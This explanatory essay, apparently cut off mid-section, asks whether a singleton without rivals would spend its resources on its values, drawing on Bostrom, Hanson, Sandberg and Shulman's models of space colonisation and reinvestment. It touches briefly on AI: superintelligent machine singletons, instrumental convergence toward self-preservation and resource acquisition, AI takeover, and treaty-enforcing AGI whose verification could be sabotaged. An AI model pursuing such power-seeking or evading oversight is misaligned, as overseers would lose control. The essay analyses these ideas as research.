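# Would a singleton without rivals spend its resources on its values?

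## What a singleton is, and the argument that it would spend

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. On his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. No singleton has existed so far. The idea interests people who think about the very long run because a civilisation under a singleton would have nobody left to overtake it.

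Some writers conclude from this that a singleton could use its wealth for whatever it ultimately wants. Agents with competitors must keep using what they gain to acquire more and to guard it, or they lose ground to agents that do. An agent with no competitors doesn't need to do this. The argument is appealing, but it combines several separate claims, and we need some terms to distinguish them.

### Forms a singleton could take

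The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability) so powerful that nothing else could endanger it or block its plans. Bostrom also includes the "transcending upload", a human mind that is copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, and that then takes over the world.

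Some singletons would have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold basically the same values, Bostrom would treat those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. A moral code could also create a singleton if it required its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow such a code and can reliably detect and punish breaches, outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone follows it. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate what the whole society does, the society has become a singleton.

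World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton among many, and a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and their elected representatives could set its policy. Bostrom warns against picturing a huge, rigid bureaucracy that keeps extending its powers. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, and its inhabitants might rarely notice it. All forms can solve global coordination problems, in which everybody would gain if all held back but each party gains by pressing ahead. Arms races are a familiar example, and a race to colonise space may be a future one. Bostrom also lists drawbacks, and thinks a singleton could turn out good, bad or neutral.

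He also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. His main evidence is that political organisation has long grown in scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection might help this trend continue, while wide use of cryptography might hinder it. Guive Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, looks at the same record and notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, but still takes conquest seriously. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration in a country that already has 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, might raise its share to something like 95%. The argument about spending doesn't depend on these odds, because it only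 concerns what a singleton would do if one existed.

### Goals, and two uses of wealth

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives his imaginary machines deliberately odd final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. He then argues that a few instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It implies that a sand-counter and a lover of humanity might look the same to an outside observer for a very long time, because both would be gathering energy and matter. The observer would see a difference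 only when they began to use those resources.

Suppose a woman owns a bakery but really wants to play the cello. Making money is an instrumental goal for her, and playing music is a final one. When she buys a second oven or a burglar alarm, she is reinvesting, which means using resources to gain or protect more resources. When she closes early to practise, she is spending, which means using resources, in this case time, directly on a final goal. If there is another bakery across the street, she may never get to close early, because every afternoon she practises, the rival owner wins customers and saves up for a better oven.

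Whether a use of resources counts as reinvestment or spending depends on the agent's goals. A telescope is reinvestment for an agent that wants early warning of asteroids, and spending for one that loves astronomy. The distinction disappears for an agent with power-maximising values, which some writers call "locust" values. Its final goal is growth and the capture of resources, so when it reinvests, it is also spending on its values.

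*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes agents at the other end, which it calls eudaemonic. They keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and conversation, even where an agent without these would get more done. The paper describes their choice as one between eudaemonic "consumption" and non-eudaemonic "investment" in enterprises whose products somebody might consume later. Spending and reinvestment are the same distinction, broadened to include the sand-counter.

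### What stops competitive pressure

In this argument, a rival is an independent agent able to take resources that the singleton holds or wants, or to threaten its rule. So a neighbour who could never breach the singleton's borders is still a rival if both want the same empty territory.

Assadi gives reasons to think that agents other than a single all-powerful one could also be free of rivals in this sense. The paper is about what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise between the visions of several powers does not count as evolutionary, even if it leaves all of them somewhat dissatisfied, because it lies within the range of bargains they could have struck. Competition that somebody has set up on purpose, such as elections or a market under law, does not count either. Assadi finds three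 conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

The most obvious example is a world government. Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force in a territory, and extends the territory to everywhere that humans or their successors control, on Earth and in space. A government with that monopoly could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-term effects. Such a government would make a chosen future possible but not guaranteed, and it would have to last. If it ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, it would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

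Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without an overarching government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked overfishing their waters. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. Assadi also cites the worldwide campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where sovereign states managed something similar.

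The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. People who can ignore their competitors without losing anything do not need to coordinate with them. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on all the major continents, but the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because the sea protected them. For most of history, no farming society had ships that could reach them.

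Assadi arranges the conditions in a flowchart and turns it into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi recommends no numbers. As an illustration, someone who gave each of the three conditions an even chance of failing would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or higher, leaving aside the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. Dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

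Two of Assadi's three conditions involve no single ruler, which matters for the question of spending. They are also hard to distinguish from a world government. The Articles of Confederation bound the American states together loosely from 1781 to 1789, and Assadi cannot say whether Weber would have counted them as one state or many. A similar worldwide confederation would raise the same question. The question is less pressing under Bostrom's definition, because an agency in his sense can be a union, a parliament or a shared code, as long as it has the two powers. A coordinated order can therefore qualify as a singleton, just as a single agent can.

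### Hard cases

Bostrom says that a stable alliance of leading powers would be a singleton, so several great powers could form one by signing a binding treaty while keeping their own governments. To be stable, the alliance must have no outside competitors and must regulate its own affairs so closely that no member could later overturn its constitution. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events in this century could shape the far future, similarly suggests that a global hegemon might be one country or company, a world government, or an allied coalition. It also sketches how a treaty might bind permanently. Two countries would give an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do practically all human work, the goal of enforcing the treaty. They would build all their military and police machines to obey the treaty, and each country would check the other's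 machines by examining their neural networks. Forethought thinks that future advances in reading such networks would make this possible at least in principle.

Assadi is more doubtful about schemes of this type, because they require adversaries to build something together without either of them sabotaging it. Such sabotage can be hard to detect. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, contestants had to write a program that looked innocent to expert readers and yet cheated. The program was meant to support nuclear disarmament by comparing a measured object with a trusted reference and reporting whether it was a warhead. The winning entry altered how many bytes of data the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A country using that code could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads that it still had. Assadi adds that if advanced AI systems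 resemble vastly larger versions of today's machine-learning systems, their workings may be hardly more transparent to them than human brains are to humans.

So a treaty creates a singleton only if it binds the powers, and otherwise it is a truce between rivals. It must also cover unclaimed territory. The powers could renounce war forever and still race one another for territory that goes to whoever arrives first. That arrangement would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a singleton to control the allocation of territory. Bostrom also notes that perfect enforcement of existing property rights would not protect resources that nobody owns yet.

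Regions that ignore each other because defence is easy do not together form a singleton, since no agency stands above them. Nor is any one of them a singleton while the others remain within reach. Yet each may be as free to spend as a singleton would be. Forethought lists lasting defence-dominance alongside global hegemony as a way to keep outsiders from interfering, and its paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* applies the idea to space. If star systems are very easy to defend, whoever holds them after the first settlement could in principle hold them indefinitely, apart from any they chose to trade or give away. The argument about spending then applies to each region, but only if nothing unclaimed is left to race for.

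Two singletons can exist at once if they are out of causal contact, which means that no ship, signal or other influence can pass between them. Bostrom allows for many such singletons scattered across the universe. The argument requires the separation to be permanent, because two civilisations that will one day meet are future rivals. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the paper, with the remark that the problem of competition returns every time civilisations from different planets meet. The expansion of the universe may eventually end such encounters, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other.

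Bostrom does not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach. Such a government would be only a local power. Bostrom argues that a local power can shape what happens inside its borders but does not escape selection, which then acts between powers. Colonies would not disqualify the Earth government if they were under the same law or too far away to compete with it.

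### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument about spending can be set down in full.

1. Rivalry is what compels agents to go on reinvesting without end.
2. A singleton faces no rivalry.
3. A singleton wants resources for something other than gaining and keeping resources.
4. The threats that remain once rivals are gone cost little to contain.
5. A singleton stays able to act on its goals.

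Therefore a singleton will spend its resources on its final goals.

The core of the argument comes from Bostrom's paper on evolution. He argues that a singleton has no external competitors, so no higher-level selection could penalise it for failing to maximise its economic output. He concludes that a singleton *could* protect eudaemonic ways of life, but he does not predict that every singleton will use this freedom. The argument needs its other three premises to get from the claim that a singleton could spend its resources on its values to the prediction that it would.

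The bakery example shows what each premise contributes. Suppose the shop across the street closes, but the owner still doesn't get to play her cello. If she worked so hard because of the rent and not the competition, premise 1 is false and the closure changes nothing. If a supermarket chain has already leased the empty shop, premise 2 is false. If she has come to love baking more than music, premise 3 is false. If fires and burglaries are so common on the street that precautions use up all her takings, premise 4 is false. Premise 5 has to exclude the cases where she owns the bakery with four cousins who can never agree on the opening hours, falls ill, or forgets over the years why she wanted to play. For a singleton, the corresponding dangers are natural disasters, aliens it has not detected, defectors in its own ranks, slow institutional decay, and value drift, which is unintended change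 over time in the goals of an agent, its copies or its successors.

A government can wrongly believe that it is a singleton, for example if an unseen civilisation is on its way. Premise 2 may look true by definition, since an order with a rival in reach is not a singleton, but the definition doesn't protect a government that is wrong about its position. The argument is also compatible with a singleton that accumulates resources for a billion years before it spends anything, as long as the accumulation serves the later spending and eventually gives way to it.

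We need a further premise, that the singleton's final goals resemble ours, to conclude that the spending would be worth having. This premise has to be separate because, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. A singleton might therefore satisfy all five premises and use every star it can reach to compute decimals of pi. It would have spent its resources on its values, but no human being would have reason to be glad of it. "Ours" is a loose word, since people disagree about what is worth wanting, but Bostrom's eudaemonic agents suggest a minimum that most people could accept: somebody is conscious and does at least some things for enjoyment.

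## Why rivals force reinvestment, and what changes when they are gone

The bakery owner stays open in the afternoon because she can see the shop across the street, but Premise 1 also has to cover agents that have never thought about competing. Competition can act on them through selection. If agents that spend grow more slowly than agents that don't, their share of the population shrinks, and eventually agents that spend very little own nearly everything, even if nobody wants this outcome. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out a detailed version of this argument, applied to the settlement of space.

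### Selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars, where useful resources are plentiful. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Colonists decide how long to stay, how many seeds to build, how fast and how far to send them, and how well to protect them against dust and cosmic rays. Because claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, Hanson assumes nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first.

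The model depends on how many new colonies one colony can expect to found. Call this number G. Let R be the resources that a colony has available when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the journey. At the very front of the wave, where every target is still empty,

G = R / (C × A).

Waiting longer raises R, building faster seeds raises C, and flying further raises A.

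Suppose G is 2 at the front, so every colony there has twice as many successors as it needs to keep its line going. A colony can give up this surplus to spread faster, for example by launching before its resources have finished growing or by sending its seeds further. It will have fewer successors, but they will reach the next empty oases before anyone else's, and after enough generations they will be the front. Another colony can then do the same to them. This continues until G falls to 1, at which point any line that went faster would die out. Frontier colonists therefore end up travelling at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

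This process removes the surplus that a colony could have spent on other things. If a frontier colony with G equal to 1 puts some of its resources into concert halls, it has less for seeds and must slow down or risk dying out. This is true even if no rival attacks it. The colony may think the race is pointless and be content to lose, but then its descendants won't be at the front.

Hanson's calculation about protecting seeds gives an idea of how much effort the race can take up. If the risk of destruction is the same for every stretch of the journey, halving that risk reduces the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to arrive to its square root. If that number was a trillion, it falls to a million, so the colony should be willing to use up to a million times more resources per seed to halve the risk.

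Selection only works like this if colonists differ in what they want and are free to act on it, their descendants tend to resemble them, and the race runs for many generations. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life in a million years' time, Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving by then and that nearly everyone has it, so nobody can escape the race with a better invention. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

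### Behind the frontier

Hanson concludes in his 1998 paper that the race would not burn everything, though the title suggests it would. He compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that their ancestors needed at the front, so they hurry after it and ignore anything slow to yield a return. Dismantling a star or collecting most of its light may take too long to interest them. A region that the wave has crossed could therefore be nearly empty and still contain vast resources. Slower waves might later use some of what remains. Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what fraction of all resources the race would use up.

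In the 2008 chapter, more activity remains behind the front. A line of colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a tiny part of its wealth behind at an oasis. Hanson thinks such leftovers are likely, and a few would be enough to fill the region soon, because the colonists who stay could develop their own oasis and send seeds to deserted ones nearby. They would also be fairly safe from conquest if, as Hanson assumes, sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up more than the conqueror gains. Long-distance weapons might still be able to destroy an oasis.

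This limits how well the model supports premise 1. Hanson notes in the earlier paper that most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier. If holding an oasis takes few resources and all the neighbouring ones have owners, the people who stayed can spend a good deal without losing their home. Selection at the frontier does little to determine their habits, since it works, weakly, against leaving anyone behind. Hanson expects that local selection might in time favour some kinds of settled life over others, but he does not analyse it. His model is much better support for the claim that rivals force reinvestment at the edge of an open frontier than for the same claim about settled space.

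### Longer jumps and fewer generations

Hanson's frontier needs many generations because its seeds make short hops. He assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, and that the fastest way to go far is to stop often and develop oases. *Eternity in six hours*, which the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, rejects this view. Once a probe is coasting between galaxies, a more distant target mostly means a longer wait before it brakes. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and then from each arrival point to the stars around it. Two or three stages would be enough to cover every star we could ever reach.

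They also find that the launch would take relatively few resources. In their most demanding case for a 30-gram payload, about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes leave at 80% of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. A swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury could power all the launches in six hours. The main hazard is dust. At 99% of the speed of light, they would send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one arrives, and they concede that dust within our own galaxy might require launching from staging points outside it.

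This plan was not designed for a race, in which settlers might burn far more to go faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, looks at that case. Suppose settlers turn a fraction f of their resources into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy for launching them. The probes then travel at

v = c × √(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. With half the resources in probes, the speed is about 87% of c. With only a tenth in probes it is about 99.5%, so settlers who give up four fifths of their probes gain roughly 15% in speed. Dust and radiation eventually limit the speed as well. Settlers can also harvest nearby systems before the long jump, and the region they need grows slowly. Even if every probe carried a hundred million times its rest energy, the region would be only 464 times wider than the one that could power a speed of 87%. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for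 speed are very small compared with what the settlers can reach.

He allows for two exceptions. Settlers might need enormous numbers of probes if the journey destroys almost all of them. Rivals who have both reached the speed limit might also send more and more probes as lottery tickets, each hoping that one of its own gets there first. The forum post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* led to a discussion with a simple game that shows how expensive this kind of contest could become. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another by using up part of what they have. Each player's share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total effort. If the players use up a and b, the first one ends with

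(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

The best choice for each, given what the other does, is to use up 0.25 of a galaxy, half of its original holding. They split the new galaxy evenly, as they could have done without using up anything, and each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. A single owner would have had no reason to use up any resources. The result depends on the assumption that using more resources always wins more territory. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, because a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources may already be enough to launch a huge number of probes at nearly top speed.

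If two or three jumps are enough, selection has little time to change what settlers value. They may still race, because they can see what they would lose by waiting. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place and can observe each other's preparations. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to all the same targets but spends its extra resources on making them faster, so it gets everything. A poorer group can sometimes win by reinvesting. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group leaves at once for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its slower competitor would take 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources nearby for the right length of time.

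So the physics makes ruinous waste less likely but does not remove the pressure to reinvest. Sandberg also warns that settlers who separate without good ground rules may be unable to enforce any later. They could then waste a lot even if the launches used few resources, because most of the value of resources may come from using them in the far future. He estimates that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

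### Growing richer while falling behind

Suppose two regions start with equal wealth and both earn 10% per period. One reinvests everything and grows by 10%, while the other spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. After 100 periods, the spender's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 29%, and after 500 it is about 1%.

The spender has still grown richer. After 100 periods it has about 5,500 times its original wealth, so the 1% it spends each period is now worth 55 times everything it owned at the start. The other region has about 13,800 times its original wealth and has spent nothing. So far, the spender has clearly got more of what it wants, unless the other region wanted growth for its own sake.

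Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, like the spender in the example, give up some growth for what they enjoy. He distinguishes two ways they can be outcompeted. They might gradually lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The spender is outcompeted only in the second way. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the more efficient agents would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

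Whether Bostrom is right about this depends on where the growth comes from. If the faster region gets richer by using its own land better, the spender loses nothing. Bostrom accepts that efficient agents without any eudaemonic qualities can benefit eudaemonic agents. For example, robots that own property and feel nothing might reduce eudaemonic agents' share of wealth but still leave them with more in total.

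But growth like this can't continue for long without new territory. In 500 periods at 9%, the spender's wealth would have to grow by a factor of about five billion billion. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, which is far slower than exponential growth in the long run. Eventually the regions will want resources outside their borders, and their relative wealth will start to matter. In Sandberg's simplest race, a region with 29% of the wealth would win none of the unclaimed galaxies, so a region that started modestly behind could miss out on almost everything still available. Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might still settle some new places, but the opportunities would run out as more efficient settlers got there first.

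A shrinking share is also dangerous if the larger region can take what the smaller one has. Sandberg assumes it would not try, since an advanced defender could destroy its own resources before they were captured, and the invader would gain nothing from the attack. This would deter only invaders who want resources, not one that wants the defender gone. Bostrom questions whether eudaemonic agents could hold out against much more efficient neighbours in the long run.

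Even a general war might not wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom argues that each side would need allies, so the war would probably not pit all the eudaemonic agents against all the others. Advanced agents may be able to bind themselves permanently to alliances, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then negotiate good terms with the coalition that eventually wins, and their partners could never go back on the deal. Bostrom describes this as a wasteful and risky detour, since the winning coalition would itself be a kind of singleton.

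### Why markets may not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic life. It isn't obvious that a government is needed, because people who value such a life could pay for it themselves. We don't normally think a state must tax investment to make sure people consume enough.

Property rights may fail. Efficient agents could rob eudaemonic agents in a coup or a series of small raids, or they could influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they are less productive, so they would probably lose more than they gained.

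The original owners' values may also change. To keep their population from shrinking, eudaemonic agents would have to live forever with the same preferences or pass them on almost undiluted to their descendants. If a few occasionally lose interest in eudaemonic life, at least as many others must become interested in it, or the eudaemonic population will shrink even if nobody takes anything from it.

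The remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they helped pay for it. Imagine a million people who all want such life to exist in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution will make hardly any difference, so they all spend their money on something else, and eudaemonic life disappears. They would all have preferred for everyone to pay into a conservation fund.

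A market could fail for these reasons, but it wouldn't have to. Permanent commitments like those Bostrom imagines in wartime might help with each problem. But if everyone relevant made such commitments and nobody could escape them, the result would again look much like a singleton.

### Selection between powers

Bostrom suggests that a government could correct the market by taxing some productive but joyless ways of life and using the money to subsidise eudaemonic ones. He prefers this to a ban because the productive ways of life could continue wherever they bring the greatest returns. Suppose the two regions in the example belong to one state. If the state takes 0.5% of the reinvesting region's wealth each period and gives it to the spending region, both grow by 9.5%, and each keeps half of the state's wealth.

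If this state has a foreign rival that reinvests everything and grows by 10%, the problem its policy addresses at home recurs between the state and its rival. If the two start with equal wealth, the state's share of the total would fall to about 9% after 500 periods. Bostrom expects a local power in this position eventually to become marginal, disappear or give up the policy. A government that foresees this may cut its subsidies at once, so competition can change how people live long before a rival outgrows their state.

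A singleton has no foreign rival growing at 10%, so it can keep the same tax forever and accept growth of 9.5%, or much less, without falling behind. This is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It still has to manage competition among its own inhabitants, but it doesn't have to maximise output.

A singleton would also have to exist early enough, and Hanson places the critical period at the start of competitive interstellar colonisation. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home can no longer reach the front in time to make a difference. Hanson grants that a strong central government that kept all colonists alike for a million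 years could set the pace of expansion, even a slow one.

Bostrom's "only" is too strong if defence takes few resources. Hanson's settled colonists, and the inhabitants of regions that Assadi describes as protected by a strong defensive advantage, could lose every race for new territory and still keep their homes and their way of life. They would be outcompeted in the sense that their share of resources would be tiny, but they might not mind. Bostrom's conclusion is more convincing about resources that nobody owns yet. A local power that spends freely will tend to lose those to one that doesn't, unless the powers agree on how to divide them and can enforce the agreement.

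The argument implies that selection wouldn't penalise a singleton for spending its resources, but it doesn't give the singleton a reason to spend them. Selection wouldn't penalise hoarding either. If the singleton's rulers had the preferences of Hanson's frontier colonists, they could keep building faster seeds with nobody chasing them, for as long as there were empty oases to reach.

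## When an agent without rivals would stop reinvesting

If selection doesn't determine how a singleton uses its resources, its own goals must. Many goals give an agent a reason to accumulate resources before spending them. A singleton that wants as many happy lives as possible may do best to build up its industry for a long time first, because it could then support far more of them. The argument therefore works only if further reinvestment eventually stops helping.

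### A rule for stopping

An agent that pursues its final goals efficiently should reinvest a unit of resources only as long as it expects the unit to produce more final value later than spending it now would.

Suppose a singleton has 100 units and can make four investments in turn, each costing one unit.

| Investment | Return | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 149 |
| Second | 10 | 158 |
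| Third | 1.2 | 158.2 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 158 |

How many of these investments the agent makes depends on what it wants. A patient agent whose value is linear in resources, so that twice as much is always twice as good, stops after the third, when its stock is largest. An agent that needs only 120 units stops after the first, because it already has more than it can use. An agent that discounts later returns a hundredfold makes none of the investments, since 50 units later are worth only half a unit to it today. An agent that values expansion itself never chooses to stop, so it makes the fourth investment even though this shrinks its stock.

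The third investment can make sense even if value is not exactly linear. If the return is certain and immediate, any agent that always prefers more to less will make it. But if the return is delayed, an agent that gets less from each extra unit will want to spend part of its stock while it waits, because a unit is worth more to it now than after the return arrives. Someone who expects a large inheritance may borrow against it for the same reason.

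The return on an investment also includes the returns on later investments it makes possible. If the fourth investment made possible a fifth that returned 5 units, the patient agent should make both and finish with 162. Research often works like this, because a discovery may be useless until someone builds on it. A singleton can therefore stop too early because it doesn't foresee what a seemingly poor investment would lead to, or continue too long in the hope of a breakthrough that never comes.

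### Why the returns run out

The returns in the example eventually fall below one unit. If there were always another investment that returned 1.2, the patient agent would always do better to wait and would never spend anything. Rendall notes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that the economist Tjalling Koopmans called this puzzle the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A real singleton, however, would run into physical limits.

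The swarm of solar collectors in *Eternity in six hours* is a good small-scale example. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn half of it into new collectors that beam energy back to the mines. It takes five years to process a load of material and put the collectors into orbit. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre supplies enough energy in five years to launch the material for several hundred more. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

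While the swarm is growing this fast, a patient agent has a strong reason to put all its energy into mining. Once the collectors surround the Sun, another one would mostly shade those already there and add almost nothing, so the agent should stop building collectors around this star. It wouldn't have to put off all enjoyment until then. By a rough calculation from the same figures, a singleton that used half its energy for enjoyment throughout would finish only a few years later.

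Other stars offer further investments, but the number within reach is limited too. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe we could ever affect. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal that leaves the Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can see lie within that distance. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to cross the gap between our Local Group (55 galaxies held together by gravity) and the next group. After that, a singleton here could gain nothing by sending anything beyond the Local Group.

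These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that there is some evidence against the model and that the limits may not hold if something very different replaces it. A singleton might then be able to reach far more, and further growth might remain worthwhile for much longer, or forever.

*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an economic model of growth with limited resources. A planner who acts for very patient people puts investment ahead of consumption until, after a finite time, the economy has as much capital as its resources allow. People then consume a steady amount forever. If the people are less patient, capital and consumption both decline. If they are extremely impatient, the planner stops investing and the economy quickly runs down. The patient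 singleton and the hundredfold discounter in the example above resemble the two ends of this range.

Some singletons would stop reinvesting early because they want their returns in a particular place. An agent that wants happy lives to exist anywhere can count lives in a distant galaxy as a return, even if nothing ever comes back from there. A dictator who wants a grander palace on Earth needs the resources brought home. Within our own galaxy, that could be possible. In the discussion under a blog post on space settlement, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a participant suggests sending back the mass of Jupiter on slow orbits over many millions of years, using only a moderate part of it as fuel. Shipments from billions of light-years away would be hopeless, so the dictator's worthwhile investments might end at the edge of the galaxy or not far beyond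 it.

### Expanding first and converting later

Carl Shulman's 2012 post applies the same reasoning to an agent that has a rival. He imagines two advanced civilisations that start near each other and settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, almost all the value the Eudaimonians could have created would be lost. If the two split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

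Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then turn their resources into happy lives. This is an example of what is now called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage.

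The Eudaimonians' only handicap during the race is that their probes must carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe already needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a library of technology, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman supposes that the extra instructions would add about a billionth to this. They could be very short, perhaps just an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. The rest of the probe may be far heavier than its data storage, so Shulman puts the loss of speed at about a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would trail the Locusts by a hundredth of a light-year, which is less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light.

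The estimate of a trillionth depends on how heavy the rest of the probe is. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload, the data might take up a few grams. If data storage makes up a tenth of the weight and speed falls in proportion to the added mass, the Eudaimonians would lose about a ten-billionth of their speed and arrive a year late after travelling ten billion light-years.

Even a four-day difference would be decisive if both sides aimed for the same stars and nothing went wrong. Shulman expects chance to matter much more, since meteorite impacts, supernovae and uneven distances between stars would affect who arrives first. Probes that fly directly to their target galaxies make fewer stops, so there would be less time for chance to offset the difference. But then launching a week earlier would also matter, and nothing in the story suggests that the Locusts would launch first.

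A slightly slower civilisation loses little only because expansion has a limit. If empty galaxies went on forever in every direction, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything else. If the two started ten light-years apart, a loss of one trillionth in speed would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years. In our universe, expansion ends after some billions of light-years. At Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light-years, the same loss of speed would put them about six light-days behind.

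The finite distance also limits how many resources anyone needs to burn along the way. Early in the race, a colony that burns its resources to speed up the frontier may help its side claim a great many galaxies. Shulman's more extreme examples include dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, so that colonists behind can advise those in front how to go a trillionth faster for a short time. The Eudaimonians would join in as long as such efforts led to more happy lives in the end. As the universe fills up, each effort can affect fewer future colonies, so by the same stopping rule the Eudaimonians would cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last places they reach.

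In the comments under the post, Hanson agreed that this could work if the agents are patient. They must first compete as aggressively as everyone else and begin to enjoy an oasis only when it is too far behind the frontier to make much difference there. Hanson thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another comment pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The probe's instructions must also survive the journey intact, which error-correcting codes might ensure.

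Rivals may also make an agent spend too soon. One commenter worried that settlers might have to use everything they had to defend the systems they captured. Someone replied that defence might interfere with very long-term plans, such as drawing energy slowly from a star system over trillions of years, but that the owners could at least use up their resources quickly on computation. If they did so for fear of an attack, they would be spending on their values, but would get less from their resources than they could have in peace.

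### Without the Locusts

Now suppose the Locusts never existed and the Eudaimonians are united. They are then a singleton and don't have to keep pace with anyone. How much they should still put into expansion depends mainly on how many resources the probes require.

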